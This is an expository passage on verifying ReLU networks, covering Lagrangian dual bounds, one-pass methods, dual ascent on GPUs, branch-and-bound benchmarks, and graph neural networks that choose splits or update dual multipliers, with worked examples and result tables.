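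The multipliers ρ can take any real values, and q(ρ) is a valid lower bound for all of them. Multipliers for inequalities must usually have a particular sign, so an algorithm has to correct any that leave the allowed range. No correction is needed here. A verifier could take ρ from any source, even an unreliable one, and the bound would still be sound.

To evaluate q, a verifier solves the blocks one at a time. In the first block, it minimises −ρ₁ᵀW₁x₀ over C. If C is a box, each input takes its lower or upper limit depending on the sign of its coefficient. In the other blocks, every ReLU is a separate problem. Let r be the ReLU's own multiplier and c the matching entry of Wₖ₊₁ᵀρₖ₊₁, with ρₙ = −1 for the output. The task is to minimise rz − ca. For an unstable ReLU, the minimum is at a corner of the triangle, so it is the smallest of three numbers:

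rl, 0, (r − c)u.

For a stable ReLU, the expression is linear in z, so its minimum is at l or u. Computing c takes a backward pass through the network, like the one that computes gradients in training, and computing zᴬ takes a forward pass, so no step requires a linear-programming solver.

The two duals have the same maximum, but their bounds can differ before an algorithm reaches it. Bunel and colleagues proved that q(μ) ≥ d(μ, λ) for any μ and λ, so at the same μ the decomposition's bound is at least as tight. This is because the decomposition minimises over a ReLU's input and output together, while the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues minimises over them separately, and the minimum of a sum is never below the sum of the separate minima. The decomposition also has one multiplier per hidden unit instead of two.

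De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) showed in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* that the two bounds are equal if λ for each layer equals the transpose of the next layer's weights times the next layer's μ. Optimising q therefore amounts to searching only part of the older dual's space, and that part always contains the best point.

### The dual of the example network

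The network f(x) = relu(2x) − relu(x) + 0.25, with x between −1 and 1, has two hidden units and therefore two multipliers. Their ReLU inputs lie in [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. Solving the blocks gives

q(ρ₁, ρ₂) = 0.25 − |2ρ₁ + ρ₂| + min(−2ρ₁, 0, 2 + 2ρ₁) + min(−ρ₂, ρ₂ − 1).

The absolute value comes from the network input, the first minimum from relu(2x), and the second from relu(x). The second minimum leaves out the corner at 0 because that corner is never the lowest of the three.

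At (0, 0) the bound is −0.75. At (−0.25, 0.5) it is −0.25, which is the exact minimum of the triangle relaxation, so no multipliers can give a higher bound. At (1, 1) it is −5.75, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

The older dual needs four multipliers for this network. With μ = (−0.25, 0.5) and λ = (0, 0), it gives a bound of −1.75, while the decomposition gives −0.25 with the same μ. The two bounds are equal when λ = (−1, 1), the value given by De Palma and colleagues' condition.

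### One-pass methods as fixed dual points

Several fast methods from 2018 compute a bound in a single backward pass. They include Wong and Kolter's formula, which BaBSR uses to choose splits, and Zhang and colleagues' CROWN. Each replaces the triangle with two lines, the triangle's upper edge and a lower line a = αz with a slope α between 0 and 1.

Salman and colleagues showed that these methods evaluate a dual function at one particular point. The backward pass gives each ReLU the weight λ that BaBSR also uses. The multiplier then follows from λ:

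ρ = λu/(u − l) if λ is positive, and ρ = αλ if λ is negative.

Multiplying by the transposed weight matrix gives the λ values for the previous layer. De Palma and colleagues proved that putting these multipliers into q gives exactly the one-pass method's bound. They also noted that interval arithmetic corresponds to setting every multiplier to 0.

The methods differ in their choice of α. Wong and Kolter use u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper edge. Liu and colleagues note that the resulting dual network is linear. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ −l, and to 0 otherwise.

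In the example, λ is −1 for relu(2x) and 1 for relu(x), so ρ = (−α, 0.5) and the bound is −0.25 − |0.5 − 2α|. The bound reaches the optimum at slope α = 0.25, which none of the fixed rules selects.

| Method | (ρ₁, ρ₂) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | (0, 0) | −0.75 |
| Wong and Kolter, α = 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.75 |
| CROWN, α = 1 | (−1, 0.5) | −1.75 |
| Best multipliers | (−0.25, 0.5) | −0.25 |

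CROWN does worst here because −l and u happen to be equal for relu(2x), and its rule for ties selects the wrong slope. On image classifiers, however, De Palma and colleagues found that CROWN's bounds were much tighter on average than those from Wong and Kolter's formula. Later versions of CROWN adjust the slopes for each subproblem.

### Climbing the dual function

To improve on a fixed point, Bunel and colleagues use supergradient ascent. Evaluating q produces minimising values for both copies of every hidden vector. Their difference, zᴮ − zᴬ, is a supergradient, which plays the role of a gradient for a concave function with kinks. The update is

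ρ ← ρ + step size × (zᴮ − zᴬ).

If zᴮ is larger than zᴬ for some unit, the update raises that unit's multiplier, which increases the penalty on the disagreement. In practice, Adam, an optimiser common in neural network training, scales the steps.

In the example, ascent can start from (0, 0). The coefficient of x is 0 there, so every x is a minimiser, and x = 0 is a valid choice. For relu(2x), any input between −2 and 0 is a minimiser, so 0 is valid again. For relu(x), the minimiser is 1. The copies are therefore zᴬ = (0, 0) and zᴮ = (0, 1), and the supergradient is (0, 1). A step of size 0.5 leads to (0, 0.5).

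The bound is still −0.75, because the term for relu(x) has improved from −1 to −0.5 but the term for the network input has dropped from 0 to −0.5. The minimising x is now 1, so zᴬ = (2, 1). Breaking the remaining ties with zᴮ = (0, 1) gives the supergradient (−2, 0), and a step of size 0.125 leads to the optimum, (−0.25, 0.5). There, x = 0 and zᴮ = (0, 0) are valid minimisers, so the two copies can agree, at the point where the triangle relaxation has its minimum.

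Breaking ties differently can temporarily worsen the bound. Choosing x = 1 and zᴮ = (−2, 1) at the start gives the supergradient (−4, 0), and a step of only 1/16 lowers the bound to −1.25. Every bound along the way is valid, so a verifier can keep the best one found so far.

The supergradient method requires a schedule of step sizes, which someone has to tune. The paper's second algorithm, a proximal method, computes some of its steps exactly. It adds a term ‖zᴮ − zᴬ‖²/(2η) to the penalised objective, where η is a positive constant, and alternates between two updates:

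1. Hold ρ fixed and move the copies towards the minimum of the extended objective.
2. Add (zᴮ − zᴬ)/η to ρ.

The squared term rules out a closed-form solution for the first update, so the method uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which replaces the objective with a linear approximation, finds the point that minimises it, and moves part of the way there. The verifier solves the same linear problem to evaluate q, so the same forward and backward passes suffice. The best distance to move follows from a one-variable quadratic equation. The algorithm updates one layer at a time and does only two rounds before it changes ρ again. Stopping early is safe because the final bound is q(ρ), which the algorithm evaluates exactly. The user still has to choose η.

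Both methods fit well into branch-and-bound. A subproblem inherits its parent's multipliers, which give a bound at least as good as the parent's because each minimisation covers a smaller set. After a split on relu(x) in the example, the inherited multipliers (−0.25, 0.5) still give −0.25 in both halves. Further ascent can reach (−0.5, 1) in the half with x ≥ 0 and (0, 0) in the other half. Both give a bound of 0.25, which proves the property. The minimisation also supplies an input for the upper bound, as a linear program does.

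Ascent still takes many steps. The branch-and-bound experiments in the 2020 paper used 160 supergradient iterations or 100 proximal iterations per subproblem, even with inherited multipliers. Jaeckle and colleagues later called supergradient ascent "quite slow".

### Batches on a graphics processor

Deep-learning software already runs the forward and backward passes efficiently on GPUs, with special routines for convolutional layers. A general linear-programming solver usually treats a convolution as an ordinary large matrix.

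GPUs are also good at doing the same calculation on many inputs at once. A verifier can therefore compute the two bounds for every hidden unit in a layer together, and it can bound many open subproblems in one batch. The 2020 experiments processed 300 subproblems at a time on the Base network and 200 on Wide and Deep. BaBSR with Gurobi had solved its linear programs one after another.

### How tight the bounds were

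Bunel and colleagues first tested the bounds without any branching. They used a convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and trained it on adversarial examples with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. For each test image, they bounded the margin between the correct class and each of the other nine, allowing changes of up to 12/255. They compared every bound with the optimum that Gurobi found for the same relaxation. Gurobi ran on four processor cores and the other methods on one GPU. They set the iteration counts so that the iterative methods took the same average time.

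Wong and Kolter's formula was the fastest method but gave much looser bounds than the iterative ones. Gurobi was extremely slow, and stopping it early did not help. With a time limit equal to the running time of 400 proximal iterations, its bounds became much worse and its running time hardly fell, because a single Gurobi iteration takes so long.

Supergradient ascent on q consistently gave better bounds than the same algorithm on the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, and the proximal method did slightly better still on average. Optimising the older dual and then putting its μ into q tightened most of the bounds, as the theorem allows, but optimising q from the start usually worked better. The gap between the duals was wider on a network trained in the ordinary way, where the older dual sometimes gave loose bounds even after 1,040 iterations.

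De Palma and colleagues repeated the test with CROWN as the starting point. A few iterations improved the loosest of CROWN's bounds, but the iterative methods took about a thousand times as long as CROWN. The test therefore did not show whether the tighter bounds would justify the extra time inside a complete verifier.

### The effect on complete verification

The 2020 paper replaced Gurobi inside BaBSR and kept the rule for choosing splits. The test covered 1,666 properties on Base, 300 on Wide and 250 on Deep, with a limit of one hour per property. The table shows average time, followed by the timeout rate.

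| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,589 s, 10.6% | 2,912 s, 50.7% | 3,007 s, 54.0% |
| Supergradient, dual of Dvijotham and colleagues | 427 s, 6.5% | 1,049 s, 20.0% | 509 s, 9.6% |
| Supergradient, decomposition | 377 s, 5.8% | 920 s, 18.0% | 390 s, 7.2% |
| Proximal, decomposition | 369 s, 5.8% | 891 s, 18.0% | 385 s, 6.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the switch to dual methods on a GPU. The choice between the two duals mattered much less.

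The 773 Base properties of medium difficulty show the trade-off most clearly, because almost none timed out with any of these methods. Gurobi needed an average of 1,409 subproblems and 1,370 seconds, while supergradient ascent on the decomposition needed 3,773 subproblems but only 137 seconds. Its looser bounds led to 2.7 times as many subproblems, but each took about one twenty-seventh of the time, so it was ten times faster overall. The advantage was smaller on the 426 hard properties, where the average time fell from 3,128 to 1,133 seconds and the timeout rate from 41% to 21%.

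This comparison favoured the GPU, since Gurobi had only one processor core. De Palma and colleagues gave Gurobi six cores and let it solve several subproblems in parallel. They tested 100 properties per network, again inside BaBSR with a one-hour limit. They also included a one-pass method that took the better of the CROWN bound and Wong and Kolter's bound.

| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
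|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, six cores | 1,352 s, 25% | 1,237 s, 17% | 783 s, 7% |
| Supergradient, decomposition | 776 s, 19% | 562 s, 12% | 229 s, 3% |
| Proximal, decomposition | 809 s, 20% | 499 s, 10% | 207 s, 3% |
| One-pass | 2,418 s, 66% | 3,043 s, 84% | 2,055 s, 53% |

The dual methods were still faster than Gurobi, but only by factors of about 1.7 to 3.8. The one-pass bounds were so loose that most properties timed out. De Palma and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that a one-pass method computes its multipliers from scratch, while an iterative method starts from the parent's multipliers and improves them after each split.

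The one-pass method also saved less time per subproblem than its speed suggests. On Base, dividing average time by the average number of subproblems gives roughly 3 milliseconds for the one-pass method and 5 for the proximal method, far from a thousandfold difference. This is probably because BaBSR recomputes intermediate bounds after every split, whichever method computes the final bound.

For that reason, BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound), the complete verifier that De Palma and colleagues built around the proximal method, computes intermediate bounds only once, for the original problem. On Base, this raised the average number of subproblems from 56,824 to 97,219 but cut the average time from 385 to 329 seconds. BaDNB also starts with few proximal iterations and switches to more when the expected gain from tighter bounds, relative to their extra running time, exceeds the expected gain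 from further splitting. This cut the average time on Wide from 230 to 166 seconds.

With these changes and a new splitting rule, BaDNB averaged 309 seconds on Base, 166 on Wide and 10.5 on Deep. BaBSR with six-core Gurobi took 1,352, 1,237 and 783 seconds. ERAN, a verifier that combined several kinds of relaxation, was slower than BaDNB on all three networks but timed out on 5% of Base properties, compared with 7% for BaDNB. ERAN's results came from a competition on different hardware, so the times are not directly comparable.

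De Palma and colleagues also tested two larger classifiers, with 16,643 and 49,411 ReLUs. On the smaller one, BaBSR with Gurobi averaged only 32 subproblems per property and timed out on 26% of properties. Replacing Gurobi with the proximal method raised that average to about 18,000 but reduced the timeout rate only to 22%. The full BaDNB verifier reduced it to 5%. On the larger classifier, the timeout rates were 36%, 34% and 14%, in the same order. Most of the improvement on these networks therefore came from BaDNB's changes other than faster final bounds.

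## 2018 to 2020: the first uses of learning, to predict dual variables and to choose splits

A dual method solves each subproblem from scratch, apart from using the multipliers inherited from the parent subproblem. Jaeckle and colleagues argue that this ignores useful structure. The lower-bound problems of different subproblems, properties and even networks have the same kinds of variables, constraints and objective, and only the weights and limits differ. The weights aren't random either, because they come from training on real data. A model trained on thousands of solved problems might therefore predict part of the solution to a new one.

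A learned prediction will sometimes be wrong, so a sound verifier can use it only where a mistake cannot invalidate a proof. Multipliers meet this condition because every choice of them gives a valid bound. Splits meet it too, because the two halves cover the whole region whichever ReLU the verifier splits. Researchers first used learning to predict multipliers in 2018, in a method for training classifiers, and applied it to splits a year later.

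### Predictor-verifier training

*Training verified learners with learned verifiers* deals with classifiers that are still in training. Training a classifier to be provably robust means penalising it whenever a proof fails, which requires a bound for every training image at every step. Optimising the dual each time would be far too slow, so the paper trains a second network to output the multipliers. The paper calls this network the verifier, but "multiplier network" is a clearer name because the network proves nothing by itself.

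Each training step works as follows:

1. The classifier processes an image, and interval arithmetic computes limits for all its hidden values.
2. The multiplier network receives the classifier's activations and the correct label, and outputs a value for every multiplier.
3. The dual function of Dvijotham and colleagues turns these multipliers into a bound on how badly any allowed change to the image could violate the property.
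4. Gradient descent updates both networks to reduce (1 − κ) × classification loss + κ × a penalty that grows with the bound.

The constant κ sets the balance between accuracy and provability. The update makes the multiplier network produce tighter bounds and makes the classifier's properties easier to prove.

A poor prediction loosens the bound but cannot make it wrong, because the multiplier network only supplies the multipliers and the training procedure still evaluates the dual function exactly. This guarantee would not hold with Wong and Kolter's dual, because a neural network would meet its constraints only approximately. The dual function used here has usable gradients, so ordinary training can improve the multipliers without examples of optimal ones.

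The paper tests two designs for the multiplier network. The direct design predicts each layer's multipliers separately from that layer's activations. The backward-forward design first passes information from the output back to the input, then computes the multipliers layer by layer going forward. This design follows the structure of the dual function, in which each term involves only the multipliers of neighbouring layers.

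The main measure was the verified error rate, an upper limit on the share of test images that some allowed change could make the classifier get wrong. On MNIST (handwritten digits), with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the method reached a verified error rate of 4.44%, compared with 5.82% for Wong and Kolter's training method. Training on MNIST was also about 25 times faster, after a correction for different hardware. On SVHN (photographed house numbers), with changes of up to 0.01, the rates were 37.56% and 40.67%. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.03, the verified error rate was 73.33%, which the paper describes as the first non-trivial result on that dataset. This training made the CIFAR-10 classifier less accurate on unaltered test images, of which it got 51.36% wrong, compared with 26.27% for an ordinarily trained one.

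These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the learned multipliers. A better test is to train the classifier with every multiplier set to 0, which reduces the bound to interval arithmetic. The table shows the verified error rates, all with κ = 1.

| Dataset | All multipliers 0 | Direct design | Backward-forward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.00% | 4.44% | 4.72% |
| SVHN | 45.92% | 42.93% | 41.52% |
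| CIFAR-10 | 72.21% | 70.79% | 71.36% |

Learning the multipliers helped on every dataset, but only by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) called the gap "surprisingly small" in *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks*, although several of them had developed the method. Jaeckle and colleagues later made the same criticism and added that interval bounds are a weak baseline.

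In the same year, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) dropped the learned multipliers in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*. They trained with interval bounds alone, starting with no allowed changes to the input and slowly raising the limit, while gradually increasing the weight on provability. Verified error fell to 2.23% on MNIST and 67.96% on CIFAR-10, with allowed changes of about the same size as before. Part of the improvement may come from larger networks and from the final check, which used an exact mixed-integer solver with a limit of ten minutes per image. They argue that the classifier adapts during training until the loose bound becomes tight for it, so training doesn't need a tighter relaxation.

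That argument does not apply to branch-and-bound, where the network being verified is fixed and cannot adapt to a loose bound. The table above gives little evidence of how close the predicted multipliers were to the best ones, because each column is for a different classifier. A branch-and-bound verifier also could not have used the multiplier network directly. That network's inputs are the activations and the label, which do not change when the verifier splits a ReLU, and its layers are sized for one classifier.

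### A graph neural network that chooses splits

Strong branching is the most accurate common rule for choosing a split. It tries the possible splits, computes the lower bounds of both halves for each, and keeps the best split. On the Base network, testing 140 candidates took roughly 200 seconds, and trying every unstable ReLU would take about half an hour per decision.

Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a graph neural network (GNN) to imitate strong branching with a tiny fraction of the computation. A GNN computes on a graph by passing messages between neighbouring nodes, using shared weights. Other researchers had already trained models to choose splits in general mixed-integer programs. Gasse and colleagues, for example, used a GNN on a graph that links each variable to its constraints. Lu and Kumar objected that such a graph treats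 all constraints alike and so makes poor use of a network's layers. They instead used the network being verified as the graph, with its inputs, hidden ReLUs and output as nodes and its weights as edge labels.

A ReLU's node carries a few numbers that describe its current state: its limits l and u, its bias, the triangle's error at zero, and the values that the linear program assigned to its variables and constraints. The verifier has these already, since it has just solved that program to bound the subproblem. The GNN also gives each node a list of 64 numbers, called an embedding, which starts at zero. It then computes a score for each possible split:

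1. In a forward pass, it updates the embeddings one layer at a time. For each ReLU, it adds up the previous layer's embeddings, weighted by the network's own weights, and scales the sum by u/(u − l). The scale is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, so an inactive ReLU blocks the message as it would block a signal. A small learned network combines the result with the node's own numbers.
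2. In a backward pass, it does the same from the output towards the input. Here it also uses the linear program's dual values, which measure how strongly each constraint affects the lower bound.
3. After two rounds of both passes, another small network turns each embedding into a score, and the verifier splits the unstable ReLU with the highest one.

The GNN passes information in both directions because the limits of a ReLU depend on the layers before it, and fixing its phase tightens the limits in the layers after it. All hidden layers share the same learned functions, so the number of parameters does not depend on the size of the network being verified, and one trained GNN can score splits in deeper or wider networks.

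### Training by imitation

Lu and Kumar measure the quality of a split by its relative improvement. If the subproblem has the lower bound L and its two halves have the bounds L₁ and L₂, the improvement is

m = (min(L₁, 0) + min(L₂, 0) − 2L)/(−2L).

The score m is 0 if the split changes nothing and 1 if both halves can be discarded. For example, if the lower bound before the split is L = −1 and the halves have bounds of −0.5 and 0.3, then m = 0.75. The 0.3 counts as 0 because a half is finished once its bound reaches zero.

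The GNN doesn't have to predict m itself, only to rank good splits above poor ones. The training procedure sorts the candidates of each subproblem into ten classes by m. For every pair from different classes, it adds a penalty of

max(0, 1 − (score of the better split − score of the worse split)),

which disappears once the better split leads by at least 1. Pairs within a class add nothing, so the GNN doesn't waste effort on ordering nearly equal splits.

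Lu and Kumar generated training examples by running strong branching on about 140 candidates per subproblem, some with high BaBSR scores and some chosen at random. They needed examples from all stages of the search, but running strong branching throughout would have been too slow for most properties. For three quarters of the properties that BaBSR could solve, they let a quick rule make up to ten splits, recorded one strong-branching decision, and repeated. This gave 17,958 training examples and 5,923 validation examples, all from the Base network. Jaeckle and colleagues report that generating the data took under 24 hours on ten processors, but at the published figure of 200 seconds per example it would take more than five days on the same processors, so one of these figures is probably wrong. Training the GNN took about six hours.

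A bad split usually produces two subproblems much like the original, so the GNN is likely to make the same mistake in both. Lu and Kumar therefore added a fallback. If the GNN's split has an improvement below 0.2, the verifier also tries BaBSR's choice and keeps the better of the two. On average, the GNN supplied 93% of the splits on Base and over 95% on the larger networks, but for one Base property the fallback supplied 65%. An optional extension, online learning, adjusts the GNN slightly during verification when the same choice has been worse than BaBSR's at least twice.

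### The benchmark

Lu and Kumar also built the benchmark behind many of the results in the previous sections, later known as the OVAL dataset. It uses three CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with Wong and Kolter's method to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The Base network has two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Wide has the same layers with twice as many convolutional filters, and Deep has two more convolutional layers than Base.

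Each property requires the correct label of one image to score higher than one randomly chosen wrong label under every allowed change to the image. The difficulty depends on ε, the maximum size of the change. If ε is small, most ReLUs are stable and any verifier finishes quickly. If ε is large, a quick search finds a counterexample and the lower bounds hardly matter. Lu and Kumar therefore used binary search to find the largest ε at which BaBSR could still prove each property. They also kept a few properties on which BaBSR timed out, most of them probably true.

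The Base properties are grouped by difficulty. BaBSR solved the 467 easy ones within 800 seconds and the medium ones in 800 to 2,400 seconds, and the rest are hard.

This procedure tests lower bounds well, but it defines a property's difficulty by how poorly BaBSR performs on it, which puts BaBSR at a disadvantage on the hard properties. The mixed-integer verifier MIPplanet was much slower than BaBSR on easy and medium properties. On the hard ones it averaged 2,251 seconds, compared with 3,128 for BaBSR, although it timed out slightly more often. The same effect may explain some of any rival's advantage over BaBSR on this benchmark.

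### What the learned splits achieved

The GNN and BaBSR ran inside the same verifier, with Gurobi solving the linear programs, so only the choice of splits differed. Jaeckle and colleagues give these results, with a limit of one hour on Base and two hours on the other networks:

| Network | Rule | Average time | Subproblems | Timeout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | BaBSR | 1,588 s | 1,340 | 10.6% |
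| Base | GNN | 753 s | 604 | 5.8% |
| Wide | BaBSR | 4,137 s | 843 | 20.1% |
| Wide | GNN | 2,368 s | 387 | 12.7% |
| Deep | BaBSR | 4,016 s | 417 | 9.2% |
| Deep | GNN | 2,309 s | 209 | 4.8% |

The GNN more than halved the number of subproblems on Base and Wide and almost exactly halved it on Deep. The time fell by 53% on Base and by about 43% on the other two, roughly in proportion to the number of subproblems, because solving the linear programs took nearly all of it. Online learning reduced the average time by a further 12% on Base, 8% on Wide and 4% on Deep.

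The training examples came from properties that BaBSR could mostly solve within 800 seconds, but the gains held on harder ones. On the hard Base properties, the average time fell from 3,128 to 1,577 seconds and the timeout rate from 41% to 22%. The same GNN produced the results on Wide and Deep without retraining, which matters because training data takes much more computation to produce as the linear programs grow.

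The GNN trained on CIFAR-10 did not transfer to MNIST. Lu and Kumar tried it on 20 properties of a small MNIST classifier, and BaBSR was better on all of them. A GNN trained on MNIST beat BaBSR on three MNIST networks, but it reduced the time by only 19% to 37%. MIPplanet was faster than both on the smallest network, which has 1,226 ReLUs.

Lu and Kumar also retrained the GNN without the values from the linear program. On 50 hard Base properties, this version averaged 1,341 seconds, compared with 1,026 for the full version and 2,467 for BaBSR. Most of the GNN's advantage over BaBSR therefore came from the limits, weights and biases, which any verifier has. The linear-program values still helped, and they require no extra computation in a verifier that already solves the program.

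### Filtered smart branching

De Palma and colleagues responded with filtered smart branching (FSB), a hand-designed rule that needs no training. It performs strong branching on a very short list of candidates, using fast bounds instead of linear programs.

FSB first computes two scores for every unstable ReLU in a single backward pass. One is BaBSR's score, but De Palma and colleagues changed which of the two phases it counts, intending to favour splits that help both halves. The other is λ times the triangle's error at zero, if λ is positive. FSB takes the highest-scoring ReLU on each score from each hidden layer, which gives at most six candidates on Base and ten on Deep. It bounds both halves of each candidate split with CROWN and with Wong and Kolter's formula, and keeps the tighter result. It then splits the candidate whose worse half has the highest lower bound.

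One-pass bounds had been too loose for discarding subproblems, but ranking a few splits is easier because the bounds only have to put the candidates in roughly the right order. Unlike BaBSR's score, FSB also tests the effect of a split on the whole network.

De Palma and colleagues compared the rules on the same properties and with the same time limit as in their test of bounding methods. They used the proximal method for the final bounds and retrained the GNN with these bounds. The table shows average time and timeout rate.

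| Splitting rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 823 s, 20% | 524 s, 11% | 234 s, 4% |
| BaBSR with the changed score | 704 s, 17% | 300 s, 6% | 256 s, 4% |
| GNN | 634 s, 14% | 275 s, 6% | 88 s, 1% |
| FSB | 546 s, 12% | 247 s, 6% | 32 s, 0% |

The GNN was again faster than BaBSR on all three networks, so its advantage did not depend on Gurobi. But FSB was faster than both and needed fewer subproblems on every network. On Deep, it needed an average of 1,702, compared with 3,959 for the GNN and 15,443 for BaBSR. Using the changed score alone was slower than using BaBSR's on Deep because it tended to split ReLUs in earlier layers, which requires the verifier to update more intermediate bounds.

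The time difference between FSB and the GNN is small on Base (14%) and Wide (10%). De Palma and colleagues left out online learning because its effect had been modest, but savings like those Lu and Kumar measured from it would nearly close these two gaps. They would not close the gap on Deep, where FSB took about a third of the GNN's time. Kumar co-wrote both papers, so a badly configured GNN is an unlikely explanation.

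The learned splitting rule was much less needed once bounds became fast to compute. Lu and Kumar had trained a model because trying out splits meant solving linear programs, but by 2021 a verifier could try out several splits on a GPU in negligible time compared with computing the final bounds. Better splits also reduce only the number of subproblems, not the time needed to bound each one. Lu and Kumar had suggested using a GNN to find good starting values for the linear programs, or to predict when solving one was worthwhile. Jaeckle and colleagues instead trained a GNN to improve the dual variables directly.

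## 2021: a graph neural network that outputs dual bounds

Supergradient ascent resembles a neural network computation because each step passes numbers backward and forward through the layers of the network under verification, then updates the multipliers by a fixed rule. Jaeckle and colleagues kept the passes but replaced the fixed rule with a trained one. Their GNN receives the current state of the dual problem and outputs a direction in which to move the multipliers. The verifier takes 100 such steps for each subproblem, then computes the lower bound by evaluating the dual function q(ρ) at the resulting multipliers.

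This GNN, which moves the multipliers, is separate from the one that Lu and Kumar trained to choose splits. They are called the "bounding GNN" and the "branching GNN" below. Both pass messages forward and backward through the layers, but they have different nodes, features and training.

### Four numbers per dual variable

The bounding GNN has one node for each dual variable, which means one for each hidden unit. The weights of the network under verification connect the nodes, and the network's inputs have no nodes of their own. Each node has four features:

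- ρ, the current value of the multiplier
- zᴬ, the unit's value as the result of the layer before it
- zᴮ, the unit's value as the input to its ReLU
- zᴮ − zᴬ, the disagreement between the two copies, which is the unit's entry in the supergradient

The verifier gets zᴬ and zᴮ from the same closed-form minimisation that it needs to evaluate q(ρ). Unlike the branching GNN, this network does not take the limits l and u as features. It gets some of that information indirectly, because zᴮ is always l, 0 or u for an unstable ReLU. Jaeckle and colleagues deliberately chose simple features and relied on message passing to supply the rest. They suggest using the same design for other activation functions, such as the sigmoid, because none of the four numbers is specific to ReLUs.

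The example network f(x) = relu(2x) − relu(x) + 0.25, with x between −1 and 1, has two hidden units and so two nodes. When all multipliers are 0, several minimisers tie, so the features depend on how the program breaks ties. De Palma and colleagues' formula sets an input to its upper limit if its coefficient is 0, which gives x = 1. They list the corners of the triangle in the order l, 0, u, and a program that keeps the first of equal values would pick l. With these rules, the features at the start and at the best multipliers are as follows.

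| Multipliers | Unit | ρ | zᴬ | zᴮ | zᴮ − zᴬ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), bound −0.75 | relu(2x) | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| (0, 0), bound −0.75 | relu(x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (−0.25, 0.5), bound −0.25 | relu(2x) | −0.25 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| (−0.25, 0.5), bound −0.25 | relu(x) | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

At (0, 0), a plain supergradient step changes only the first multiplier, because the two copies agree for relu(x). A step of any size η lowers the bound from −0.75 to −0.75 − 8η. Moving in the direction (−0.25, 0.5) instead raises the bound steadily until it reaches −0.25. The fixed rule cannot produce this direction from these features, because it computes each unit's change from that unit's disagreement alone. Message passing allows a rule that also uses information from the other units, which could produce it.

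### From features to a direction

A small two-layer network turns each node's four features into an embedding of 32 numbers. If h is the list of features, the embedding is

m = P₁ relu(P₀h + p₀) + p₁,

where the matrices P₀ and P₁ and the vectors p₀ and p₁ are learned and shared by all nodes.

A forward pass then updates the embeddings one layer at a time. For unit j of layer i, the new embedding is

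m′ᵢ[j] = relu( A₁mᵢ[j] + A₂(Wᵢm′ᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)[j] + A₃ × average of m′ᵢ₋₁ over the unit's neighbours ).

A₁, A₂ and A₃ are learned 32 × 32 matrices, while Wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and biases of the network under verification. (The paper prints bᵢ₋₁, which has the wrong length for this sum.) The three terms have different roles:

- The first keeps information from the unit's own embedding.
- The second passes the previous layer's embeddings through the network's own layer, treating each of the 32 entries as a separate signal. Existing software for convolutional layers can do this efficiently.
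- The third ignores the weights and takes the plain average over the units in the previous layer that connect to unit j.

A backward pass does the same in the other direction:

mᵢ[j] = relu( B₁m′ᵢ[j] + B₂(Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ(mᵢ₊₁ − bᵢ₊₁))[j] + B₃ × average of mᵢ₊₁ over the unit's neighbours ).

The forward pass carries information from earlier layers to later ones, and the backward pass carries it back. One round is enough for every unit to influence every other, and Jaeckle and colleagues use only one. Both formulas also use an embedding for the output, although the output has no dual variable and the paper doesn't define any features for it. In the example network, the two hidden units are in the same layer, so the output is the only link between them.

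Jaeckle and colleagues average over neighbours, dividing the sum by the number of neighbours, to help the GNN work on networks with a different architecture. On Base, a unit in the second convolutional layer has up to 128 neighbours in the layer before, and a unit in the first fully connected layer has 1,024. On Wide, the numbers are 256 and 2,048. Without the division, a GNN trained on Base would receive sums about twice as large when it ran on Wide. The division applies only to the third term, so the weighted sum in the second term can still change in size from one network to another.

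Finally, a learned list of 32 output weights turns each embedding into one number. These numbers form the direction d, and the verifier updates the multipliers by

ρ ← ρ + η d,

where η is the step size. It then recomputes zᴬ and zᴮ at the new multipliers and runs the GNN again. Jaeckle and colleagues would ideally have jumped to the best multipliers in one step, but they expected this to require a GNN too large to run quickly.

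With these sizes, the bounding GNN has about 7,400 parameters, whereas Base has about 106,000 weights and biases. As with the branching GNN, the GNN's parameter count does not depend on the network under verification. It is also a poor guide to running time. A supergradient step sends one number per unit through each layer in each direction. A GNN step does the same to compute the features, then sends 32 more numbers per unit. Over 100 steps, the GNN sends about 3,300 numbers per unit in each direction, compared with 500 for the 500 steps of supergradient ascent that Jaeckle and colleagues used as their baseline. A GPU processes the 32 signals in parallel, so the running times should differ much less than the amounts of arithmetic.

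### A step size that grows on paper

An ascent method usually has to take smaller steps near the best multipliers. In the second half of the table, for example, the bound is already the best possible, but both units still have a disagreement of −2, so a plain supergradient step of size η would lower the bound by 8η.

Jaeckle and colleagues give this reason for reducing the step size over time. The formula they print, however, is

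ηₜ = η₀√t,

which grows with t. Their initial value is η₀ = 0.001, so the step size would be 0.01 at step 100. Jaeckle (2022), in *Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, the doctoral thesis that restates the method, has the same explanation and the same formula.

The intended rule is probably η₀/√t, which falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 over 100 steps. Bunel and colleagues reduced the step size over exactly this range in their branch-and-bound experiments with supergradient ascent, but linearly. The choice matters to anyone who reimplements the method, because if the GNN output the same direction at every step, the multipliers would move about 36 times as far under the printed rule as under the probable one. A trained GNN could partly compensate by outputting smaller numbers near the optimum, but it would have to detect the optimum from the features, because it does not receive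 the step number.

### Why no output can invalidate a bound

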